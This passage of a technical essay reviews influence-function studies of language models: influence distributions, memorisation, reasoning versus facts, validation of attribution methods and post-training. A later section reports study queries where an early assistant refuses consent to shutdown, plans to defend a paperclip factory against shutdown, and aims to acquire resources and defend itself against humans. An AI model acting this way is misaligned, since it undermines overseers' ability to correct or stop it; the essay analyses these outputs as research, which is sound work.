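Clauset and colleagues define α differently, as the exponent of the probability density, p(x) ∝ x^(−α). Integrating the density gives the share of documents that score at least x:

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

The exponent here is α − 1, whereas the printed formula has α. This difference affects which moments are finite. The nth moment of a distribution is the average of xⁿ, and the standard deviation is finite only if the second moment is. When α is the exponent of the density, the nth moment is finite only if α is greater than n + 1. With the printed formula, α only has to be greater than n.

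The paper's account of the moments matches the density convention. It gives n + 1 as the threshold for the nth moment and reports an infinite standard deviation for all three queries above. Under the printed formula, all three would be finite because every α is above 2. The exponent in the formula should therefore probably be −(α − 1), and the reported values make sense as density exponents.

For α = 2.1, it makes a large difference whether α is read as the density exponent or as the exponent in the printed formula. Newman shows that if α is the density exponent, the top fraction P of the population holds a share P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of the total. Applying this result to the printed formula requires raising α by one, to 3.1.

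| Tail with α = 2.1 | Density convention | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents above ten times the minimum score | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Share of the tail's influence in its top 1% | 66% | 9% |
| Standard deviation | infinite | finite |

These shares apply only to the tail, which is the top 0.01% of the documents scanned, and assume an unlimited supply of documents. In a tail of 500 documents, the top 1% is five documents, and their share would usually be well below 66% because such a small sample tends to miss the rarest and highest scores. When the standard deviation is infinite, the value calculated from a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

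### How many documents it takes to explain a completion

Influence can be spread very unevenly over documents even if the highest scores are small. For the eight queries, scores above 0.1 were rare and no document scored above 1. Scores can exceed 1 for other combinations of model and query, such as the 810-million-parameter model on the clips problem, where a document of repeated tokens scored 1.089.

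If influence scores simply added up, it would take 600 documents with a score of 0.1, or 6,000 with a score of 0.01, to account for a completion with an information content of 60 nats. Grosse and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to conclude that the completions they examined were learned from the combined contributions of many documents.

The influence scores of 600 documents may not sum to their combined effect, because the model's response to all of them at once may be far from linear. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training examples in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The predictions correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects across a range of datasets, even when they were far off in size. Their theoretical analysis shows that this correlation need not hold in general.

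The scores also apply only to the finished model, and the same document may have had a much larger effect early in training. If the 60 nats are calculated from the finished model, they measure only the uncertainty left after training. Training has usually improved the log-probability by much more than that, compared with an untrained model that guesses among tens of thousands of tokens. So the figure of 600 means only that a handful of extra documents with typical scores would not get the finished model close to certainty. It is not an estimate of how many documents the model learned from.

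### Memorised passages

Influence functions can detect at least obvious cases of memorisation, since the top documents for queries with famous quotations contained the passage itself. This makes it less likely that low scores simply reflect a failure to detect memorisation.

In one query, the prompt is the opening of the Gettysburg Address and the completion is the next three sentences. The top document for the largest model reproduces these sentences and has a score of 0.452, so another copy of the document would make the completion about 1.57 times as probable. But for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top document, which quotes the line in full in a review of a different novel, scores only 0.009.

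The model presumably gives Tolstoy's line such a high probability that another copy could hardly raise it. A small score per document can therefore reflect either generalisation or thorough memorisation of a text that occurs many times. The content of the top documents can distinguish the two, since all of them repeat the same sentence. Dividing the score by the completion's information content would also change the comparison. If the model gave the line a probability of 99%, its information content would be only 0.01 nats, and a score of 0.009 would become 0.9 per nat.

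Other work confirms that repetition makes attribution harder. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them, and reports that redundant documents make attribution methods perform worse. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines the same problem without a gradient approximation. It uses 1,000 models with 1.3 billion parameters to compare all the influences on a record that has near-duplicates with those on a unique record.

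Grosse and colleagues found no clear case in which the model had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, apart from quotations and similar passages. They considered documents filtered by shared words the most relevant to this search, because copied text should share many words with its source. They did not rule out that the model had memorised text in subtler ways. They also never saw one document dominate the influence on a query, as the influence scores declined continuously from the highest.

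### Influence per nat for facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared how much influence documents have on factual and reasoning queries. For each query, they ranked the documents with positive scores and added up the influence per nat from the top down. At every point in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual queries than for reasoning queries. The totals also varied more among factual queries, a few of which had lower totals than the reasoning queries. The differences in total influence and in variation were both larger on the 35B model.

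The researchers interpret the lower totals as evidence that the models rely less on each document when reasoning. They think the results vary more for facts because factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a sample may or may not contain by chance. The 35B model received more obscure factual questions, which could have made its results vary more, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared only the 36 prompts given to both models.

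Influence per nat was also higher overall on the 35B model, which Ruis and colleagues take as a sign that larger models learn more from each document. Grosse and colleagues display scores that are not divided by information content, and these are lower for the larger model. Larger models usually predict text better, so their scores are divided by a smaller information content, which could account for some of this contrast.

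Completion length may also explain part of the difference between facts and reasoning. A document about Mount Everest can help with most of the uncertain tokens in a one-sentence answer. A document that states 3 × 7 = 21 helps with only a few tokens of a worked solution, but its score is divided by the information content of the whole solution. The control queries, which need no reasoning, had more influence per nat than the reasoning queries and varied more, but most of their completions are short, so they can't rule out an effect of length. Comparing influence on single tokens with similar information content would be a fairer test.

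### A larger share at the top for reasoning

To measure how concentrated influence is, Ruis and colleagues plotted the 500 highest influence scores for each query against their ranks on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means that influence falls faster with rank, so the top documents hold a larger share of it.

| Average slope | 7B, correct answers | 7B, wrong answers | 35B, correct answers | 35B, wrong answers |
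|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Factual | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

On the 35B model, the lines are steeper for reasoning. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level for correct answers, but only at the 10% level for wrong ones. On the 7B model, there is a slight difference for correct answers, which disappears when all queries are included.

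Even on the 35B model, the difference is small. With a slope of −0.36, the 100th document has 19% of the top document's score, and the top ten account for about 7% of the influence of the top 500. With a slope of −0.32, these figures are 23% and about 6%. The slopes correspond to density exponents of about 3.8 and 4.1, so influence is much less concentrated for both kinds of query than for the paperclips query, which has an exponent of 2.1. Clauset and colleagues warn that fitting straight lines on logarithmic scales can give inaccurate exponents, though any bias would probably be similar for both kinds of query.

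The evidence therefore supports the claim that influence on reasoning is widely spread in two of the senses. Individual documents contribute little per nat, and many of them influence several queries of the same kind. The evidence does not show that the top documents hold a smaller share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. On the 35B model their share is slightly larger, although the total is lower.

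Ruis and colleagues had expected the influence on factual answers to be concentrated in fewer documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, so many documents contribute to recalling it. The answers to factual questions often appeared several times among the top 500 documents. Most of the pretraining data also consists of news and other web pages, which are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant reasoning, so useful documents may continue further down the rankings for factual questions.

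They also warn that the steeper slopes may be noise. The query with the steepest line (−0.45) is a request for the slope between (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its most influential document is a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island in 1946. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but seemingly irrelevant documents appeared more often in the 35B rankings than in the 7B ones. Single scores can also be inaccurate. In tests where Sindlinger and colleagues knew which training texts were relevant to a fact, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked texts were relevant.

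Ruis and colleagues doubt that noise explains the difference between slope queries and factual queries, because noise should affect all queries equally. This argument isn't fully convincing, because influence on reasoning is weaker, so errors of the same size would stand out more at the top of the reasoning rankings and make the fitted lines steeper. Repeating the fits after dividing each score by the length of the document's gradient, as the researchers did before searching the documents for answers, would help settle whether noise explains the difference.

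### Documents missing from the sample

All of these results come from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, while the corpora of current models contain trillions. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might depend on documents so rare that the sample contains none of them. In that case, the low influence per nat would result from looking only at unimportant documents, and the important ones might contain the answers.

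The researchers first reply that the top documents are clearly relevant to the problems, and that the sample contains the answers to many reasoning steps but these are not highly influential. This is good evidence for arithmetic on the 7B model, but much weaker evidence for slopes and linear equations, because they seldom found answers to the reasoning steps in those problems in the sample.

The influence of documents is significantly correlated between queries on the same task, but mostly not for the control queries. These results show that documents in the sample have a shared influence on worked solutions, but this would still be true if a few documents missing from the sample had a much larger influence on each query.

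Ruis and colleagues add that a model is unlikely to depend on rare documents for something as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. Their argument is persuasive for the arithmetic. Each slope problem uses four coordinates between 0 and 100, which can be chosen in about 100 million ways, so the model can't have retrieved most of its solutions whole. But one coordinate can be subtracted from another in only about 10,000 ways, few enough for a model to memorise.

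Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million documents are enough to match the ten best documents found with the TF-IDF filter. This seems to support the sample size, but matching those ten may be a low standard for reasoning, and the estimate doesn't imply that 5 million documents include the most influential ones in the corpus.

The sample probably understates the influence of the most influential documents in the full corpus. Newman calculated that the highest value in a sample from a power law grows in proportion to n^(1/(α − 1)), where n is the sample size. If the full corpus were a thousand times larger than the sample and the fitted lines continued, its highest score would be about 12 times the sample's for reasoning on the 35B model and 9 times for facts.

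The sample is good evidence against dependence on moderately rare documents, but it can't rule out dependence on a few very rare ones for each problem. Suppose again that the corpus is a thousand times larger than the sample, and that each of the 60 reasoning queries has 100 decisive documents. The sample would then contain about six of these 6,000 documents on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about 1 in 400. With only ten decisive documents per query, that chance would be about 55%. To look for very rare documents, researchers could search the whole corpus for the results of the individual reasoning steps and compute influence scores only for the documents that contain them.

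## Whether a high score shows that a document mattered

Searching more of the corpus would help only if high influence scores identify documents that affected the model. Researchers could test for an effect by retraining the model without a document, by adjusting the finished model slightly to fit the document better, or by training the finished model on the document for one more step. A document could have a large effect in one of these tests and almost none in another.

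### Retraining, adjustment and one more step

When people ask whether a document mattered, they usually mean how the model would differ if developers retrained it from random weights without that document. Developers could compare the probabilities that the old and new models give the completion. The difference would include all of the document's effects on training, such as preparing the model to learn from later documents. But removing one document among billions would probably change the probability less than shuffling the training data would, so researchers would need many runs to detect the effect.

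Influence scores approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the finished model's parameters would adjust if a document were given slightly more weight. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores only against the PBRF and did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens during training.

One more training step, as in the tail-patching test that Chang and colleagues used, leaves out the settling. For the simplest kind of step, with learning rate η, the completion's log-probability changes by approximately

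Δf ≈ −η ∇f(θˢ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θˢ)

This is the plain dot product of gradients, multiplied by the learning rate. In the earlier two-parameter example, the dot product ranked document A first, while the damped score ranked document B first. One more step on A would therefore help the completion more than one on B, even though B would help more after the parameters had settled.

Neither adjustment nor an extra step measures how the model first acquired an ability. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, a circuit that copies earlier text. If the name Zorald Pfaff has already appeared and "Zorald" appears again, the circuit makes "Pfaff" more likely. The circuit needs attention heads in at least two layers. One head marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find the token that followed "Zorald" earlier, so each is of little use without the other.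 The curvature matrix G is based on a linear approximation of how the network's outputs depend on its parameters, so it can't represent learning in which several sets of parameters have to change together.

Suppose that an output equals a × b, where a and b stand for the two halves of a circuit and both start at zero. Raising either one alone has no effect because the other is still zero. A linear approximation therefore predicts that no document can change the output, although documents that raised both parameters to 2 would bring it to 4. Once training has raised both, the approximation works well for small changes, but only to a circuit that already exists. The documents that built the circuit may have low scores by then because the finished model predicts them well, so a low score is weak evidence that a document was unimportant during training.

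### Validation on small networks and the smallest language model

Comparing the scores with retraining would have taken far too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF. They computed the PBRF directly by starting from the finished weights and optimising the modified objective, which works reliably for small networks. They used two regression datasets, two collections of small greyscale images and one of small colour photographs. From each dataset, they chose ten test examples at random. For each example, they scored 500 random training examples and calculated how well the scores correlated with the PBRF.

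EK-FAC correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product did on every dataset, so the curvature correction improves the estimate. It was about as accurate as LiSSA, the iterative solver used in earlier studies, and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. The results were similar for the 810-million-parameter language model, averaged over five queries, including those about inflation, the bullet and shutting down the assistant. The researchers could not be sure of solving the PBRF's optimisation problem accurately for a model of this size, so they approximated the solution with many training steps.

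A good correlation over 500 documents is only weak evidence that an estimator ranks the top documents correctly. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including any from the top 0.01%, and the lists that Grosse and colleagues describe contain the top 50 or 100 of roughly ten million. An estimator could order typical documents well and still make large errors on the few with extreme scores.

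Grosse and colleagues did not run this validation on the 52-billion-parameter model, whose high-scoring documents are the most abstract. To save memory on that model, they also split each of the matrices A and S into two blocks and ignored the relations between the blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this extra approximation only slightly reduced the correlation with the full EK-FAC scores. On the largest model, they checked the compression of the query vectors but did not compare the scores with the effect of any real change to the model's weights.

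Researchers could check this directly, without retraining, by taking the posts about Nickelback that ranked highly for the smallest model and the satire that ranked highly for the largest, and training each model on each document for a few steps. If the satire raised the log-probability of the Bieber answer more than the posts did in the large model, and less in the small one, the claim about abstraction would no longer depend on EK-FAC. The test would measure the effect of a few extra steps rather than the change after the parameters settle, but a few hundred short runs would take very little compute compared with pretraining.

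### Choices that affect the top of the list

Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents with nearly all of their influence in a few tokens often seemed irrelevant. They write **a** for the list of a document's influences, one per token, and mark the document as spurious if

‖**a**‖₂ / ‖**a**‖₁ > 2/3

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared influences, and the denominator is the sum of the influences' absolute values. If k tokens have equal influence and the rest have none, the ratio is 1/√k, which is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. So the filter removes documents whose influence comes almost entirely from one or two tokens.

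The researchers leave open whether these documents reflect errors or real influence. Some may be genuine one-word matches, in which case removing them makes a list look less lexical than it is. The filter also relies on a method of dividing influence among tokens that can be misleading. For the query about the composition of water, this method highlights "of" in the top document, while a method that erases tokens highlights "water" and "hydrogen".

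The filter also doesn't remove every trivial match. For a query about a plan to make paperclips, the document displayed for the smallest model repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times. But the filter probably did not create the contrast between model sizes, because the crowdworkers read unfiltered lists and still found the largest model's documents more relevant for arithmetic and code.

Ruis and colleagues divided each document's influence score by the length of its gradient before they read documents or searched for answers. The influence score is the dot product of a query vector and the document's gradient, so it equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query vector has length 1. A document with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 1, while a document with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. Dividing by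 gradient length changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.5, which reverses the order.

The division favours documents specifically related to the query over documents that would change the model a lot in many ways. This is sensible for finding relevant text. But in the example, adding a copy of the document that now ranks first would have only half the estimated effect of adding a copy of the other. The documents that Ruis and colleagues describe are therefore the ones best aligned with the query, and they may not have the greatest estimated influence.

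Both studies also leave out the attention layers, which could affect how abstract the top documents look. Some attention heads, such as induction heads, help copy exact strings, so documents with repeated wording might rank higher if the scores included attention. But attention also connects distant parts of a text, so leaving it out may hide thematic or procedural influence too. The direction of the bias is unknown without scores for both the attention weights and the other weights of the same model.

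### Deleting documents and training again

Deleting many documents at once makes retraining more informative, because the combined effect may be large enough to measure. Ruis and colleagues did this with a 7B model fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. They removed fine-tuning examples according to their influence and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by the similarity of their gradients. This result also supports using influence scores, which estimate changes in log-probability, to predict the accuracy of generated answers. The derivation doesn't cover that step, and the researchers knew of no earlier work showing that it holds.

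However, the test used fine-tuning data, while the study's conclusions are about pretraining data. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, so each example makes up a larger share. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to work less well for fine-tuning, because many different settings of the weights fit the data and the optimiser's tendencies determine which one the model ends up with. If they are right, success in fine-tuning is some evidence that the method works for pretraining, and failure is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. Either way, the method still needs to be tested on pretraining documents, which Dai and colleagues have done only with tiny models.

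*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports a failure of this kind. It examines abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score every fine-tuning example by its effect on the average log-probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions. In one high-scoring example, the response declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In one low-scoring example, the response answers an obscure question about music.

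The researchers deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking or doubled their weight, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. If the scores were accurate, deleting the most helpful examples would make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight would make it abstain more. Instead, the effects were unstable and sometimes went in the opposite direction. When the researchers tried other weights, they found no consistent relation between the size of the change and its effect. The paper cites other studies, including one by Li and colleagues, that found little advantage for influential examples over random ones.

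Yet the same examples had large effects when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the responses. Replacing them with refusals increased abstention, and replacing them with responses that encourage answering reduced it. Both changes had a much larger effect than the same changes to randomly chosen examples. The researchers found a similar contrast between rewriting and reweighting for refusals of unsafe requests.

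Rewriting the responses suggests that the ranking picked out questions closely related to the behaviour, even though it could not predict the effect of deleting them. Rewriting does not test the influence formula, because a new response has a different gradient from the old one. Deleting highly relevant examples could still have little effect if the model could already decline questions before fine-tuning, or if the remaining 97.5% of the examples made up for the missing ones.

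### Finding the source of an invented fact

Researchers can test a ranking without deleting any documents if they know which ones taught the model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on facts that appear nowhere in its pretraining data, so the source of each fact is known. In one task, the model learns that an invented function always returns the same value. In the other, it learns rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. The questions use a format that doesn't appear in the documents that teach the facts.

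For a fact stated in N documents, recall is the share of those documents that rank in the top N. With 50 invented functions, random rankings would score about 0.02. EK-FAC scored 0.70 when one document described each function, but 0.45 when 50 differently worded documents did. With the same change, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. Sindlinger and colleagues also found low precision in their tests, which suggests that the poor results are not specific to this benchmark.

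The researchers then added distractors, documents in the same format as the questions but about other functions. These lowered EK-FAC's recall and reduced TRAK's to almost zero. BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout because each function has a unique name. The gradient methods therefore often missed links between questions and documents that were plain in the text.

Some of these misses may not be errors. Recall counts only documents that state the fact, and Chang and colleagues found that these don't always have the largest effect on the answer. The distractors are the only training documents in the questions' format, so they might well help a model answer questions in that format. Because recall doesn't directly measure a document's effect on the answer, BM25's high recall doesn't show that it measures influence better than EK-FAC does.

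When the researchers looked at individual tokens, they found that the evidence for a fact lay in just a few of them. Averaging over a whole document mixed this evidence with noise from the rest. The usual loss makes the problem worse. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The right-hand side contains the gradient of a different loss, the negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. A token that states the fact therefore counts for little once the model has learned the fact well. Using the log-odds gradient instead restores its weight, and keeping only each document's highest-scoring tokens removes much of the noise. The table gives the results for plain dot products on the function task, with 50 documents per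 function and distractors:

| How the document's score was computed | Recall |
|---|---|
| All tokens, usual loss | 0.01 |
| Top ten tokens, usual loss | 0.30 |
| All tokens, log-odds loss | 0.35 |
| Top ten tokens, log-odds loss | 1.00 |

With the distractors included, random rankings would achieve a recall of 0.01. Across several methods and settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds loss also improved performance in retraining tests by a factor of up to 4.9. Standard scores therefore miss some documents that matter for retraining, not just documents that happen to state the fact.

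The factor 1 − p may also contribute to the trend with model size. Suppose a document contains the phrase "Consumer Price Index", and a small model gives "Index" a probability of 0.5 after "Consumer Price", while a large model gives it 0.99. The factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so "Index" counts one-fiftieth as much towards the document's gradient in the large model. Documents that mostly repeat predictable phrases would then lose influence as models improve, and less predictable text on the same theme could take their place.

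The lower influence would be accurate as a measure of adjustment, but the same documents may have mattered a great deal earlier in training. This factor can't explain the whole pattern, because documents containing the answer still ranked highly at every model size for simple facts and famous quotations.

### Agreement between methods

Another way to check EK-FAC is to compare it with a method that makes different approximations. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the curvature matrix altogether. The method makes many small random changes to the finished weights, while pulling them back towards their original values and towards a low training loss. After each change, it records the loss on every document and the log-probability of the completion. The score is

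score(z) = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A document scores highly if the completion tends to become more probable when the document becomes easier to predict. Near a simple minimum, this gives approximately the same result as the inverse-curvature formula, because the weights vary most in the directions where the loss is flattest.

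Unlike EK-FAC, the Bayesian method covers the whole network, including attention layers, and it can also be restricted to the MLP layers. Running it both ways on one model would show how much leaving out attention changes which documents rank highest. EK-FAC also has errors that more data can't remove, such as those from assuming that a layer's inputs and output gradients vary independently. The Bayesian method's random changes may not explore the surrounding weights properly, and researchers have no rigorous way to choose some of its settings. It also requires a pass over all the documents after each recorded change, so EK-FAC takes less compute for large scans with many queries.

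On an image classifier, the two methods selected similar or identical training images, such as other terriers for a picture of a terrier. The paper reports that the Bayesian method matched the best existing methods at predicting the results of retraining. On a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method also found strong relations between tokens with the same meaning, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". These are chosen examples from one model, so they are not evidence of a trend with size, but they suggest that influence across different wordings is not merely a product of EK-FAC's approximations.

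Other comparisons found less agreement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate models that represent texts as vectors, and three use shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same type but little between methods of different types. Agreement between types varied with the task but hardly with the model.

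The low agreement between gradient rankings and word-overlap rankings fits the view that influence is more than lexical overlap, though noise in either ranking would also lower it. Gradient methods also agree only moderately with each other, which is more worrying for claims about particular documents. Two researchers could scale the gradients or correct for curvature in equally reasonable ways and get noticeably different lists of influential documents.

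Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can perform similarly in practice because they agree on which of two documents matters more, even when they disagree about the whole ranking. These two kinds of agreement are closely related, however. Their test uses the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which document another method ranks higher. With this single input and no constant term, the prediction always follows the first method's order or always reverses it. Its accuracy is therefore nearly fixed by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

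accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|) / 2

A τ of 0.4 is only a modest correlation, but it means that two methods put about 70% of document pairs in the same order. This is weak evidence that they agree on the few documents at the very top.

### Findings that do not depend on exact rankings

A ranking can be wrong about many individual documents and still be right about the kinds of documents near the top. Random errors would fill a list with typical documents from the corpus, mostly news and other web pages. But documents on calculating slopes filled about 2% of the top 100 places for slope queries on the 7B model. Random lists would contain that many only if nearly 100,000 of the 5 million documents showed how to calculate a slope, which is hard to believe.

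Errors in the scores are also unlikely to explain the correlations between slope queries. Independent errors in two sets of scores usually lower the correlation between them, so the average of 0.32 on the 7B model may well be an underestimate. An error common to all queries could have raised that average, but it should also have raised the correlation between factual queries, which was only 0.06.

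The comparison between model sizes is most convincing where both lists of documents show a clear pattern, as with keyword matches and satire for the Bieber query, because random errors would not produce either list. The comparison is weaker where the smallest model's documents were irrelevant, as for the word problem about a babysitter, because larger errors in that model's scores would also produce irrelevant documents.

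The scores still support a claim about how finished models would respond to more data: for some open-ended completions, more text on the same theme would help a large model, while more text with the same words would help a small one. They don't establish that the large model originally learned to write parody from satire, because that is a claim about training. They also can't support claims about a single document, such as that the Brexit satire was responsible for the Bieber answer. Small differences in the size or concentration of influence, like those between reasoning and factual queries on the 35B model, are also unreliable because a systematic error could produce them.

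A document's absence from the top of a ranking is weaker evidence than its presence there. Ruis and colleagues seldom found the results of arithmetic steps in the most influential documents, and this is part of their case against retrieval. But with invented functions, EK-FAC missed more than half of the relevant documents when there were 50 for each fact. Simple products must appear in far more documents than that, and the factor 1 − p would reduce the contribution of the token that states a familiar result.

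Rescoring the arithmetic documents with the log-odds loss would show how much this matters. The case against retrieval would be much weaker if documents containing the steps of a particular problem then ranked highest, and stronger if worked examples with other numbers still did.

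## What post-training adds and what it only brings out

Even perfect scores for pretraining documents would not fully explain an assistant's behaviour, because developers train the model further after pretraining. This post-training can teach the model something new, such as a fact that appears nowhere in its pretraining data. It can also make the model often give a response that it gave only occasionally after pretraining, which is called elicitation.

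*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) turns this distinction into formal definitions, using a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's capability boundary contains every problem for which pass@k stays above zero as k grows without limit. Training expands capability if it lets the model solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Elicitation is an improvement in efficiency, which means that both models can solve a problem but the trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt.

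If these definitions are taken literally, almost nothing counts as expansion. A language model gives every next token some probability above zero, so it would eventually write any solution, unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens. In practice, elicitation is therefore a matter of degree. Raising the probability of a response from 25% to 95% adds about 1.3 nats to its log-probability, while raising it from one in a billion to 95% adds about 21. Calling the larger change elicitation would be misleading, since nobody would ever have seen the base model give that response.

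### Possibility and preference

To explain a response, we need to know why the model could produce it at all, and also why the tuned model prefers it to the alternatives. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the tuned model's preference is the sum of two terms:

log [p_tuned(a) / p_tuned(b)] = log [p_base(a) / p_base(b)] + shift

Suppose a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down. The base model refuses 10% of the time and otherwise consents, and post-training raises the refusal rate to 90%. The log-odds of refusal rise from -2.2 to 2.2 nats, a shift of 4.4 nats. Pretraining documents can explain why the base model refused 10% of the time rather than once in a billion attempts, but they can't explain the shift by themselves.

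Grosse and colleagues say their scores show which documents help make a response part of the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, but not why the final assistant gives that response rather than another.

Pretraining still affects the shift indirectly. Many weight settings fit the fine-tuning data, and the base model's knowledge helps determine which one training reaches. Two base models could therefore learn different things from the same fine-tuning examples.

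### An assistant that refuses to be shut down

Three of the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined come from conversations in which an early assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's interests. In the shutdown query, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant replies that it enjoys living and learning, would prefer to continue existing, and does not consent.

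For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 documents all share short strings with this exchange but have little or no connection to it in meaning. One is about Anglican churches in colonial America that had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority. Another says that an Israeli government without a majority has no right to continue existing.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document is a science fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave Hal, their ship's computer. Hal is sorry they can't stay and asks why, while one of the crew keeps a hand near the cutoff switch. In the next document, a man dying of thirst in a desert comes face to face with a snake. The third is a dialogue between the body parts and moods of someone with chronic illnesses. It came from a separate search of documents that share words with the query, where it ranked first.

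The researchers see a common theme in these three texts, a desire to keep living or operating when the end is near. It fits the desert scene well, but the dialogue less so. In the dialogue, Depression asks whether they can just stop breathing, although the narrator says at the end that she always makes it through. In the rest of the list, the researchers mostly found science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often with some desire for self-preservation.

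In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggests thinking like a superintelligent agent with a goal. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down and continuing until resources run out. In the superintelligent query, the user only asks about the assistant's goals, and the assistant says it aims to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans. For the largest model, the top documents for both queries were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclips query were about the well-known thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclips.

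One article that ranked highly for the superintelligent query argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. For the smallest model, the example is a text about hacking servers for the game Minecraft, where players "gather resources, survive and defend" themselves. Both documents overlap with the assistant's answer, but only the article connects self-defence with an AI's goals.

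The article also describes such a machine as a danger to avoid, while the assistant speaks as the machine. Text that warns about a behaviour can therefore make it more likely, at least in the pretrained model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play comes from imitating examples such as Hal and from learning explicit descriptions of how certain agents behave. They found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, so they think the imitation is highly abstract.

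"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also considers whether, instead of imitating, the model represents an agent's goals in detail and plans how to achieve them. If it did, documents about complex plans would probably be among the most influential, but the paper found none there. It calls this weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many documents that none of them ranks highly. It favors imitation as the simpler explanation.

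The researchers say they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant, because it was larger than any of the models they scored. Extrapolating the trend from 810 million to 52 billion parameters suggests that the documents influencing its outputs would be at least as abstract.

Another problem is that the documents might explain the type of conversation rather than the refusal. The scene with Hal would probably also help a model predict an AI that agrees to be shut down, because it contains a polite computer, a human request and a switch. Researchers could check this by scoring documents by how much they affect the difference between the log-probabilities of refusing and consenting, as Dai and colleagues did with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If Hal's scene still ranked highly, it would be evidence about the refusal itself; otherwise, it would only help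 explain how the model can speak as a computer.

### An argument against short lists

The role-play results suggest a general argument about what pretraining documents can explain:

1. Post-training selects among behaviours that pretraining made possible.
2. Pretraining's contribution to such a behaviour comes from many documents with related themes.
3. Therefore, no short list of pretraining documents explains the behaviour.

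The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a list of documents explains an output only if it accounts for most of pretraining's contribution to that output. By a looser standard, ten stories about reluctant computers might explain a refusal quite well, because they show a reader what kind of text the model is continuing. But removing them from the corpus would probably barely change the behaviour.

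The argument depends mostly on the claim that many documents contribute. If that is true, a short list of pretraining documents cannot explain the behaviour, whether or not post-training only selects among behaviours learned in pretraining. The claim about selection gives us a reason to look for an explanation in pretraining. If post-training taught the model an entirely new behaviour, its source would be the post-training data, and the absence of a short pretraining list would tell us little.

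The evidence that many documents contribute is reasonably good for role-play, but weaker than for other behaviours. No single document dominated the influence on any of these queries. However, Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws for eight queries, and the two role-play queries, one about shutdown and one about paperclips, had the heaviest tails. Their influence was therefore unusually concentrated in the top-ranked documents, perhaps because stories and essays about AIs resisting humans are only a small part of the corpus.

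### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most recent evidence on selection concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts math or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

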